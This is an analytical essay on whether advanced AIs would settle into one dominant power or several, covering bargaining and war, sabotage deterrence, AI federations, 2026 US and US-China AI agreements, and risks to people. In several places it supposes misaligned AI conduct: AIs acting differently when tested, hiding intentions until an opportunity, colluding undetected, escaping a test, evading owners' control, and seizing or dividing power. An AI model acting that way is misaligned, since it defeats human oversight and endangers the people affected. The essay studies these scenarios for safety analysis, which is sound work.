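War destroys things that both sides want, so rational powers should prefer a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail to reach one. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger AI can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and the weaker 40 − 10 = 30. Both would be better off with any peaceful split that gave the stronger AI between 50 and 70.

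One of Fearon's two main obstacles is private information. If each AI believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and they can't both get 60 out of 100. Comparing their strength might not settle the disagreement, because a weak AI might get a better deal by bluffing and a strong one might want to hide its best weapon, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

The second obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Suppose the resources yield 100 a year for ten years, and each side would lose 50 by fighting a war. The AIs are equally strong today, but from next year the leader would win a war 90% of the time.

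If the follower attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450. If it waits, the leader could give it all 100 from the first year. After that, the leader would expect 0.9 × 900 − 50 = 760 from a war and wouldn't accept less, which would leave the follower at most 140. Waiting is therefore worth at most 240, so the follower attacks. An equal split for all ten years would have given each of them 500, but the leader can't convincingly promise to keep to it.

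The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, especially commitment, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The follower in the example attacks because of what the leader will be able to do next year, not because it objects to the leader as it is today.

Fearon also considers whether wars happen because the parties can't divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne. He finds this explanation less convincing because they could take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are really commitment problems too. Two princes could toss a coin for the throne if each trusted the other to accept losing.

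### Could AIs keep their promises?

AIs might be able to solve these problems in ways that states can't. An AI could show a rival its code and parameters, or lend the rival a copy of itself to test in thousands of situations where betrayal would be advantageous. In principle, this could reveal both how strong the AI is and whether it would keep a deal.

The rival would need to know that the same software was running in every data centre, with no hidden copies elsewhere. Nobody can yet read a model's aims from its parameters. An AI might also behave better than usual if it detected that it was being tested, and even an honest AI's promise would mean little if its developer could retrain it next year. Disclosing an AI's parameters is also dangerous, since a rival could search them for weaknesses or run the AI for its own purposes.

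Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest using an AI inspector to limit what an inspection reveals. The inspector would examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site followed the rules. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which is easier than trusting each other but still requires a reliable way to check an AI.

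Two AIs could go further and build a joint successor whose aims combine theirs, then hand everything over to it. Once it had replaced them both, neither would be left to break the deal. If one was stronger, it would probably insist on more weight for its own aims. Millidge suggests a related bargain in which AIs divide the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. He notes that strategy games don't allow this kind of deal because one player's gain is another's loss, whereas real AIs could both gain from avoiding a long stalemate.

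The handover is the risky part, because each AI would have to check that the successor had the agreed aims, and each could gain by secretly keeping some data centres. They might reduce this risk by transferring control gradually. If two equal AIs had each handed over half their resources, the successor would be as strong as both of them together and could punish cheating by either. But it would have to discover the cheating first, and it would still be weak early in the process.

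If every power joined, and the successor could prevent any threat to its supremacy, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though it arose by consent and served several sets of aims. If only two of five powers joined, the successor would be one of four powers, and the other three might unite against it.

Aims could also converge without a deal. Wu suggests that selection may keep reinforcing the goal of survival in different AI systems, so they could end up with similar abilities and behaviour. But AIs that each care mainly about their own survival can still be enemies. Convergence would produce a single population only if the AIs wanted the same outcome for the world and didn't care which of them achieved it. Owners with opposed interests would tend to prevent that. Two hostile armies, for example, would keep training their AIs to serve opposite sides. This obstacle would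 disappear if the AIs stopped obeying their owners.

### Could threats of sabotage preserve the balance?

Where powers can't trust each other's promises, threats might keep them separate instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a system of such threats, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States could start by spying on a rival's superintelligence project, then secretly tamper with its training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling systems, and as a last resort fire missiles at it or threaten other targets.

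Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this the default because a data centre is much easier to attack than to protect. Sites above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it. The threat of attack would work without a treaty, as long as all the states understood the situation.

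However, states would need to maintain the balance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want them to make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a wider war. Inspections would help states avoid attacking ordinary AI services, and large data centres should be far from cities. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose joint off-switches, and they do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

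*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing but warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them.

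That paper's precedents for sabotage include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. They show that states sabotage dangerous projects, but they are weak evidence for a mutual standoff, because neither Iran nor North Korea could sabotage the American nuclear programme in return. The attacks also didn't stop North Korea from building a bomb.

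MAIM also conflicts with the way several powers survive in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. There, a follower survives by protecting itself, but MAIM requires every major project to stay vulnerable. The two could work together if sabotage could ruin a training run without permanently disabling the rival. But if the same cyberattack could also disable the rival permanently, the vulnerability that prevents a monopoly would make conquest easier.

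### Would the balance survive new technology and space travel?

Even if several powers survive the first transition to advanced AI, one might later come to dominate the others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses a possible second transition, in which a further leap in technology gives one of the remaining powers a decisive strategic advantage. For example, Hanson's em clans might compete for years until one of them built an AI far more capable than any em. A coalition that had contained the previous leader might then have little time to contain that clan.

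Expansion into space could have an even larger effect, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought argues that a country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by claiming resources in space. If a country had 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system, it would keep those resources even after others caught up technologically. A country with 60% of world output might take more than 60% of the solar system if the first to arrive could shut out the rest, but Forethought leaves open whether that is possible.

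Millidge thinks long-distance space warfare mostly favours the defender, so an AI with enough time to establish itself would be hard to dislodge. An AI could therefore gain nearly everything beyond the Earth without conquering its rivals, by stopping them from launching probes. He estimates that it might have to block launches for thousands or even millions of years, until its most distant colonies were secure, and a single successful launch could break its monopoly.

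The same premise could also preserve several powers. If five AIs each settled a different region and defence did beat attack, none could conquer the others. But the premise is untested, since nobody has fought a war between stars. An attacker that couldn't occupy a settlement might still be able to destroy it, and the settlers would then depend on deterrence again.

Distance might also divide a single dominant AI, even one that had defeated every rival on Earth. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a colony there would wait over eight years for an answer from Earth. If the colony's AI kept learning in the meantime, its aims could drift from those of the AI that sent it, and the two might become rivals.

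## Could a federation of AI populations hold?

A federation of AI powers would set common rules on some matters and let each member decide the rest. For example, five AIs might each run their own research and trade but accept a common ban on attacking each other's data centres. The federation would hold only if every member, including the strongest, expected to do better by keeping the rules than by breaking them.

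### What would cognitive federalism consist of?

Tinkering with Time, Tech, and Culture describes each of the five components of cognitive federalism in a single line and leaves out most of the details.

- Federated inference means running some models locally and others in large shared data centres. A hospital might use a small model on its own servers for patient records and a large outside model for research questions. Open-weight models already make this possible.
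- Tripartite identity means that the state, the market and peers each vouch for a participant. For an AI agent, a government register might name its owner, a bank might confirm that it pays its debts, and other agents might report how it has behaved. Engineers could build all of this, but the essay has no rule for disagreements. If an identity needs all three confirmations, any one of the three can erase it. If it needs only one, a forger only has to fool the weakest.
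- A negotiated topology is a network whose layout the participants agree among themselves, so that nobody can control it or shut it down alone. The internet works roughly like this. But control can also come from outside the network. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips.
- Reversible rights to computing power would let someone withdraw a member's use of chips and presumably restore it later. The essay leaves open who would decide.
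- Treaties between models would include escalation clauses that people can read. A clause might require a model that detects an intrusion to alert both owners within an hour, and forbid it to counterattack without a named person's approval. Anyone could write this clause today, but nobody can yet verify that a capable AI would obey it under pressure.

Local inference is ready to build, and the identity system and the network are mostly ready. The rights to computing power and the treaties are much vaguer, although a federation would depend on them most when its members were in conflict. The essay calls for seven kinds of tools to be built within two to three years, including protocols for treaties between models, but includes no designs for them.

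The essay's main argument for a federation is that political, financial and "cognitive" powers (those that control AI) can't win outright without destroying each other. Even if this is true, it shows only that outright victory is unstable. The three might fight indefinitely, or two of them might dominate the third.

The first essay in the series, *Ideas and Execution No Longer Win*, is more cautious. It argues that companies with huge data centres can absorb any new idea and deliver it to all their users at once, while a start-up with the same idea would need 18 months to reach 1% as many people. It leaves open whether distributed systems can compete with this in the long run, and says that historically they rarely have. That may be a good reason to build alternatives before control becomes too concentrated, but it is hard to reconcile with the later claim that federation is the only stable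 arrangement.

### Could a federation hide a singleton?

Reilly's "Multilarity" draft is much more specific about what would keep AIs independent. Reilly sets out five conditions and argues that a system that fails any of them will eventually become a singleton. The draft is one person's proposal, dated 30 July 2026, and will expire on 31 January 2027 unless he renews it.

| Condition | What it requires | How a system could lose it |
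|---|---|---|
| Plural loci | Several participants that are independent in substance, not just in name | Models with different brands come to share the same ancestors |
| Verifiable provenance | Outsiders can check where each gain in ability came from | A participant controls the records about itself |
| Non-absorbable identity | No participant can take over another's keys or decisions on its own | A temporary grant of authority never ends |
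| Exit and fallback | Every participant, including every person, can leave and keep working | Leaving becomes so slow and expensive that nobody does it |
| Negotiated interfaces | Neither side can change the terms of a connection alone | One participant sets all the terms and learns from everyone else |

Reilly's main warning is that many apparent powers may conceal a singleton. He proposes to measure this with the effective number of lineages, which is

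1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one lineage's share of the total. Suppose ten equally large companies build on two base models, five companies on each. The effective number is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If nine of the ten use the same base model, the number falls to 1 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2.

He also wants to measure how quickly different AIs become alike, for example by training on each other's outputs. The draft gives an invented example in which the difference in their behaviour halves every 210 days. At that rate, about 9% of the difference would be left after two years.

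The draft's test of independence is weaker. Two participants count as separate if they differ in at least four of seven respects: model lineage, training data, later reinforcement learning, who controls them, who holds their keys, legal jurisdiction and hardware. Three American companies might differ in five of these, and so count as separate even if their government could command them all. For questions of power, who controls an AI should probably count for more than the other six respects combined.

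Companies could also cheat by creating shell participants that vouch for one another. Reilly therefore sets no target score, and he would trust a controlled test of an attempted takeover more than any document. But he leaves collusion as an open problem. Five AIs could meet all his conditions and still secretly act as one, and his measures wouldn't detect it.

### Why do federations form and fail?

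The political scientist William Riker saw federations as bargains. According to Volden's *Origin, Operation, and Significance* (2004), Riker argued that political leaders form them for expansionist and military reasons. Small states might give up some independence because together they can take more territory or resist an enemy that would defeat them one at a time.

In Riker's theory, federations need a military threat, though scholars dispute this. A federation of all the major AIs would have no outside great power to fear, but its members might still fear a stolen AI, a newly built one, or a member that was growing too fast. If they had united mainly to contain a fast-growing leader, they would have less reason to stay together once they had succeeded.

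In *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) describe two ways for a federation to fail. The centre can be so strong that it overwhelms the members, or so weak that they enjoy the benefits without contributing and the federation falls apart. Reducing either danger tends to increase the other.

The United States had a weak central government in the 1780s. Congress could ask the states for money but couldn't tax anyone, and the states often paid late or not at all. The constitution that took effect in 1789 gave Congress the power to tax. Riker thought the new system was politically centralised from the start.

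An AI federation could have the same trouble with contributions. If each member had to give a tenth of its computing power to a common defence against cyberattacks, each would have an incentive to give less and rely on the others.

### Do the members need a centre at all?

A standard model of repeated cooperation shows when members would contribute without a central authority. Suppose each of n members can spend 1 a year on shared security, and every 1 spent produces benefits worth b, which all members share equally. If b is more than 1 but less than n, everyone gains when all contribute, but each member would save money by letting the others pay.

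Suppose the members all stop contributing forever as soon as one of them cheats. A member that cooperates gains b − 1 every year, while a cheat gains b(n − 1) / n once and nothing afterwards. If members value next year's gains at a fraction d of this year's, cooperation pays as long as

(b − 1) / (1 − d) ≥ b(n − 1) / n

With b = 1.2 and d = 0.8, up to six members can cooperate, but a seventh would make cheating worthwhile. If b rises to 2 and d stays at 0.8, any number can cooperate. Members also have to care enough about the future. If b is 1.2 and d falls to 0.5, not even two members can keep cooperating. An AI that expected to overtake the others next year might care very little about future cooperation with them.

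The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found real groups that had cooperated in this way for centuries. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines communities that managed shared water, pasture and fisheries under their own rules. She and Vincent Ostrom used the word "polycentric" for an order with many independent centres of decision-making and no single ruler above them.

On some Spanish canals, farmers took turns drawing water. The next farmer waited nearby and could see whether the current one was taking too long, so monitoring took almost no extra effort. In many of the groups that lasted, penalties started small and rose with repeated offences.

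AIs that share a power supply or a chip factory might watch each other in much the same way. But a farmer who took too much water couldn't destroy every other farm, whereas one successful attack by an AI might permanently disable a rival. A small penalty for a first offence would be useless against such an attack. Many of Ostrom's groups also lived under governments that could stop serious violence. A polycentric order therefore seems better suited to AIs' everyday disputes over energy, chips and trade than to preventing a surprise attack.

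### How strong could the centre be?

If the members do need a centre, something has to limit it. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (De Figueiredo, 2005) argues that federal rules last only if both the centre and the members have reasons to follow them. Whether they do depends on the benefits the centre provides, the penalties it can impose and what members would lose by leaving. A constitution can also help members recognise when to resist the centre together.

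Suppose five AIs each have a strength of 1 and the centre has a strength of 2. The centre can stop any one member, so no member would want to resist alone, but three together can stop the centre. If the constitution bans the centre from switching off a member's chips without a vote, all five will recognise a violation immediately, so each will have more reason to expect help from the others.

If the centre had a strength of 6 instead, it could defeat all five members combined. If it could also resist outsiders and control the most important affairs of the world, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, regardless of its constitution. The members might remain independent for centuries, but only as long as the centre chose to respect their independence.

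The centre with a strength of 2 isn't a singleton, because a coalition of members can overrule it. But the members' freedom depends on at least three of them being willing to fight, so the federation still relies on a balance of power. Its advantages over an ordinary balance are agreed rules, a common store of information and some force of its own to use against a single attacker.

This works much less well if one member is far ahead. Suppose the largest member has a strength of 6 and four others have 1 each. A centre that could stop the largest member by itself would need a strength above 6, and the four small members couldn't stop that centre without the largest member's help. A centre with a strength of 3 could stop the largest member if all four small members joined it, since together they would have 7. The four small members could also stop this weaker centre, by 4 to 3. But if even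 one small member stayed neutral, neither group would be strong enough.

Real strengths don't add up so simply, but the example suggests that limits in a federation are much easier to impose before one member pulls ahead. The rules would also need to change as the members grew at different speeds, and a member that had benefited from the old rules would probably resist.

Cryptography might limit the centre in another way. Five members could agree to use chips with a built-in lock and each hold one key, with any three keys enough to switch the chips off. This would give "reversible rights" a definite meaning without a single controller. If thieves had an independent 10% chance of stealing each key, they would have about a 0.9% chance of getting at least three, compared with 10% if there were only one key.

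If all five members guarded their keys with the same AI, one flaw in it might expose them all, and the risk could rise back towards 10%. Three members could also conspire to switch off the other two, and a member that knew how to alter its own chips might remove the lock.

### What would enforcement need?

Suppose a member gains s by cheating, inspectors have a probability p of catching it, and the penalty costs it F. Cheating doesn't pay if

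p × F > s

If hiding some chips is worth 10 to a member and inspectors have a 25% chance of finding them, the penalty must exceed 40 to deter it. But if the hidden chips would let the member defeat everyone else before inspectors found them, no penalty could deter it, because nobody would be left to impose one. Inspectors would have to catch cheating while the federation could still respond.

The members of an AI federation would first need to count computing power. This is easier than reading an AI's aims, since chips are physical objects and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. However, a member could rent chips in another country, so the federation would have to track who uses each chip as well as who owns it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump,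 calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Members would also have to secure their models' weights. A thief who copied them could create a new power that had never agreed to the federation's rules, and the other members might blame the original owner for whatever the copy did. Open-weight releases would cause a similar problem.

Finally, inspectors would have to audit what members do with their chips. A member could stay within its limit on computing power and still secretly train an AI to attack the others. The inspectors would need to see training runs and test the resulting models without giving one member's secrets to another. They would also need to be independent of the members and of one another, so they couldn't all use the same AI to search for violations.

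### How much of this exists today?

Today's agreements are between people, companies and governments, not AIs, but they show how much supervision rivals will currently accept.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls should cover dangers such as biological weapons and stop models from breaking into other systems. The accord imposes no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

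The outside auditor is the part of the accord most relevant to a federation. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a common auditor or require a single testing method, so one company's auditor might pass a model that another's would fail. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* says that governments may later turn the commitments into law. Even then, the accord covers only American companies and does nothing to stop one of them from outgrowing the rest.

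In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company might notice problems that someone testing a finished model would miss. These promises are voluntary too, so a company could restrict the evaluators' access when it mattered most.

The American government has also been reluctant to impose rules that might slow its own companies. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier AI because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He eventually signed a directive that officials presented as a voluntary collaboration with the companies (Fortune, 2026). A leading member of a federation would have the same reason to resist any rule that might help others catch up.

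The talks between the United States and China are a closer precedent, because these are rival powers with their own AI industries. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

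In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent says the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents. Such warnings could be valuable if, for example, an American AI escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, because the American government could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But a warning channel gives neither side a way to inspect the other's data centres or punish it for breaking a rule.

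The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but the new one doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, the two governments could easily disagree about what they had promised, for example whether a person must approve every strike or only the general plan.

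Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. At the signing of the White House accord, he predicted that the competition over superintelligence would have a winner and a loser, and said "you're probably not going to have a second place". A government that believes this may still agree to exchange warnings, but it has little reason to accept a federation whose main purpose is to protect the second power from the first.

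## Would people be safer with several populations than with one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively answer yes. Their argument begins with a thought experiment in which each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population survives instead, about a tenth of it will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful allies.

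### How many allies would people need?

Whether a tenth is enough depends on what the allies have to do. A single friendly AI might be able to shelter people from the rest, or the friendly AIs might have to outvote or outfight them. The table shows the chance of having enough allies among twenty AIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned. Their alignment is independent in the middle column, while in the last column a shared training method makes them all aligned or all misaligned.

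| Allies needed out of 20 | Independent alignment | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |
| 11 (a majority) | Less than 0.0001% | 10% |

If twenty AIs all share the same fate, people are no safer with them than with one. Independence makes people much safer if one or two allies are enough, but less safe if they need five or more, because it almost guarantees that only a small minority of the AIs will be allies.

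Real AIs would probably fall between the two columns, since models from different developers already make many of the same mistakes. Suppose there were a 50% chance that a shared method made all twenty turn out the same way, and a 50% chance that each turned out independently. The chance of at least one ally would then be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 88% = 49%.

The result also depends on the 10% figure, which is only an assumption. If each AI instead had a 60% chance of being aligned, a majority of twenty independent AIs would be aligned 76% of the time. People would then be safer with twenty AIs than with one, even if their safety required an aligned majority.

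The same arithmetic favours a single AI if one misaligned AI can do irreparable harm by itself. Suppose alignment is much easier, and each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned. A single AI then has a 10% chance of being misaligned, but with twenty independent AIs there is an 88% chance that at least one is misaligned. A reader commenting on Naam's essay about the Singleton and Plural worlds makes a similar point, comparing a variety of AIs to a variety of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

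Whether several populations would be safer depends a lot on whether one friendly AI can protect more than one hostile AI can destroy. If a hostile AI broke into a country's banks, a friendly one might restore the accounts from backups within days. If the hostile AI released an engineered virus, a friendly one might design a vaccine just as quickly, but factories would still need time to make billions of doses. Naam, who strongly favours many AIs, says he would reconsider if he believed that one model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

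### Would AIs bargain without people?

People might have some influence even if few AIs were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose two hostile AIs each have 49% of the world's power and people have the other 2%. Neither AI can beat the other alone, but either can with human help, so both have a reason to offer people good terms. If the AIs had 55% and 43% instead, people's 2% couldn't change the result, so neither AI would gain much from their help.

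Even at 49% each, the two AIs could ignore people by making a deal with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect superintelligent AIs to do this. AIs might be able to inspect each other's code and agree on how to divide the world. People couldn't check such an agreement, and they could offer little that the AIs couldn't take. On this view, people would get no share of the resources whether there was one misaligned AI or several.

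Their argument is strong if none of the AIs is aligned, but weaker if some are, because those AIs would bargain for human interests. Suppose aligned AIs have a tenth of all power and the AIs divide everything in proportion to power, as in the bargain that Millidge describes. The aligned AIs would then control a tenth of all resources on people's behalf. A single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned would give people the same share on average, but with a 90% chance that they get nothing. Anyone who cares mainly about survival should much prefer the guaranteed tenth.

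The deal could also collapse, because AIs with opposed aims might distrust each other and go to war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could then die as bystanders, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They concede that if such conflict were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on a single AI. But they don't estimate how likely it is, which leaves a large gap in the case for several AIs.

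Wu thinks rivalry between AIs could protect people even from AIs that care nothing about them. If one AI expected to gain from exterminating humanity, its rivals might stop it to keep it from growing stronger. AIs might also be too busy with each other to attack people, who could use the time to recover some of their power. Wu concludes that a bad outcome is still possible with several AIs, but that people would at least have some choice.

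An AI that protects people only to weaken a rival has no reason to continue once the rival is gone. It might also harm people to weaken the rival, for example by destroying a power grid that supplies both a city and the rival's data centres. Rivalry makes it less likely that all the AIs will cooperate to kill everyone, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to look after people.

### Can AIs correct each other's mistakes?

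With a single dominant AI, developers may get only one attempt at alignment. With several AIs, they may be able to try again if the others can contain one with bad aims. If developers had five independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41%. If they learned enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance to 20%, then 30%, 40% and 50%, the overall chance would be 85%.

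These figures assume that people notice and survive every failure. A misaligned AI might behave well for years while it waited for an opportunity, and developers would meanwhile copy its training methods instead of correcting them. Competition could also leave them too little time to study a failure before releasing the next model.

Aligned AIs can make mistakes too. Wu imagines people asking an AI to make them happy, and the AI drugging everyone. If it rules alone, no other power can reverse the mistake. With several AIs, people and AIs could agree on limits in advance, and the others could restrain or switch off any AI that broke them. But the others would have to recognise the mistake, and AIs that had learned the same wrong idea of happiness might all approve of the drug.

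Naam would like developers to have their AIs checked by rival companies' AIs. A rival's model would probably share fewer faults with the model it was checking, and the rival would be glad to find a problem.

Having AIs check one another works only if they don't conspire and someone can act on what they find. If an American company's AI discovered that a Chinese military model was dangerous, it couldn't make the Chinese army switch that model off.

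### The danger of one controlling group

A single dominant AI could obey perfectly and still cause a disaster if the wrong people controlled it. Naam argues that the evidence for this danger is far better than the evidence for runaway AI, because concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, whereas fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who want a singleton.

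Naam's view comes partly from his family's experience. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father did not learn how much the government had lied until he moved to the United States and read uncensored books. Naam also compares AI to the printing press. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI declared that the Church had to control printing because it could spread serious evils. Within a few decades, Martin Luther had used the press to break the Church's monopoly. Naam concludes that rulers often call a technology dangerous when it is mainly dangerous to them.

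The comparison supports his suspicion of rulers better than his claim that AI is safe to spread. A printing press can't build another press or choose what it prints. If AI agents can act alone and copy themselves, we can't learn much from the history of printing about how dangerous they are.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. If AI could do their work, a few people might seize a country without anyone else's consent. The report identifies three main risks:

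- A head of state or company could replace people with AIs that are loyal to him or her personally instead of to the law.
- Someone involved in developing an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which might survive in later models and in the armed forces that use them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a takeover before others could respond.

If a plot needs 500 officials and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. If 500 copies of one AI replace the officials and all make the same choice, the chance falls to 1%.

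Having several AI powers would help against a group that wanted to rule the whole world, because the other powers could resist. It would do much less to protect citizens from their own rulers. If five states each had an army of obedient machines commanded by a small group, the world would be multipolar, but nobody outside those five groups would have any power. Citizens might be able to flee to a better-run neighbour, which they couldn't do under a bad singleton, but a ruler who no longer needed them as workers or soldiers would have less reason to treat them well to keep them from leaving.

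Protecting citizens requires dividing power within countries as well as between them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers publish rules for how their AIs should behave, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. A government could adopt all these safeguards even if it had the only advanced AI in the world.

### Could people lose control without a takeover?

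The arguments so far concern AIs or people who deliberately seize power. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes how a world with many AIs could go wrong without anyone planning it. In its best-known story, companies automate their management because AI managers are faster and cheaper. These companies trade mostly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web. Human directors gradually lose track of what the companies are doing. The web keeps growing until it consumes or destroys things people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

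If one company in the production web slows down to protect people, its competitors take its customers and the web continues without it. Critch therefore argues that we should study such processes as well as individual AIs, since aligning any one AI wouldn't stop the process.

One could argue that these AIs are misaligned, since no shareholder wants to suffocate and an aligned manager would warn its shareholders long before the air ran out. But a warning may not be enough, because each company's shareholders might agree that production should fall and still prefer that other companies cut theirs. They would need an agreement that covered every company, including those in rival countries. Aligned AIs might help people reach one, so the story is most convincing if competition moves too fast for people to negotiate an agreement in time.

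*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI rebels.

A government that gets most of its money from oil depends less on its citizens' work than one funded by their taxes, so it can often ignore their demands more safely. A government funded by taxes on a few AI companies might be in a similar position.

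People could also become richer while losing influence. If the economy grows a hundredfold and human incomes double, people's share of the economy falls from nearly 100% to about 2%. They can buy twice as many goods at today's prices, but AI companies can easily outbid them for land and electricity, and for political influence if it is for sale.

Gradual disempowerment can happen with only one AI power, but competition between several makes it harder to prevent. A country that reserved certain jobs for people would have a less productive economy, and probably a weaker army, than a rival that didn't. An aligned singleton, having no rivals, could reserve those jobs without falling behind. This is a serious argument for a single power, or at least for a federation strong enough to make common rules. But a bad singleton could disempower people just as thoroughly, and there would be no other country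 left as an alternative.

### Would competition reward bad AIs?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will shape AIs' aims. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ and pass on their traits, and that some traits lead to more copies than others. AIs can meet these conditions because developers make many versions, base new models on successful ones and abandon those that fail. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to favour AIs that replace people, deceive others and gain power, whatever most developers want.

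Even a small growth advantage could let AIs that don't protect people become the majority. If 1% of AIs devote no resources to protecting people, and this lets their numbers grow 2% faster than the others' in each round of copying, they will make up half the population after about 232 rounds and 99% after about 464. At one round a week, reaching 99% would take about nine years.

But developers and governments can change what selection rewards. If customers refused to buy careless AIs, or courts made their owners pay for the harm they did, protecting people could become the cheaper strategy. The 2% advantage would then turn into a disadvantage, and the careless AIs would slowly disappear. This would work only if all the important powers had similar rules and people could tell a careful AI from one that only pretended to be careful.

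Millidge also argues that ruthless competition need not destroy everything people value. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* explains his argument that billions of years of such competition on Earth have produced enormous variety instead of one perfect competitor. When a species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, for example as its predators or parasites. This shrinks its advantage and gives rarer species a chance to spread. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

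Competition can also favor cooperation, because groups whose members help each other often defeat groups whose members don't. Millidge thinks many human values come from this. Affection holds a group together, and anger at cheats discourages people from exploiting it. Similar traits have evolved separately in mammals, birds and social insects, so he thinks AIs that compete with each other might develop them too.

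Cooperation tends to evolve among parties that have roughly equal power, interact repeatedly and remember who cheated. This is a good reason to doubt that a world of many AIs would lose everything we recognise as valuable, but a much weaker reason to think people would be safe in it, because AIs might meet these conditions with each other but not with people. Humans are unusually cooperative animals, and they have still driven many other species to extinction. AIs could likewise develop friendship and justice among themselves while treating people as we treat wildlife.

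### How do groups of AI agents behave?

Nobody can test a society of superintelligent AIs, but researchers have studied groups of weaker ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) collects 13 case studies and divides the failures of such groups into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents want the same result but their actions don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different aims reach a result worse for all of them than some available alternative. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, as when two shops secretly agree on a price.

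In one of their own experiments, they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, one on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules. The American rules required drivers to move right for an ambulance, and the Indian rules required them to move left. The two fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models. Both fine-tuned models came from the same base model and had the same goal, so neither shared ancestry nor a shared goal guarantees that AIs will work well together.

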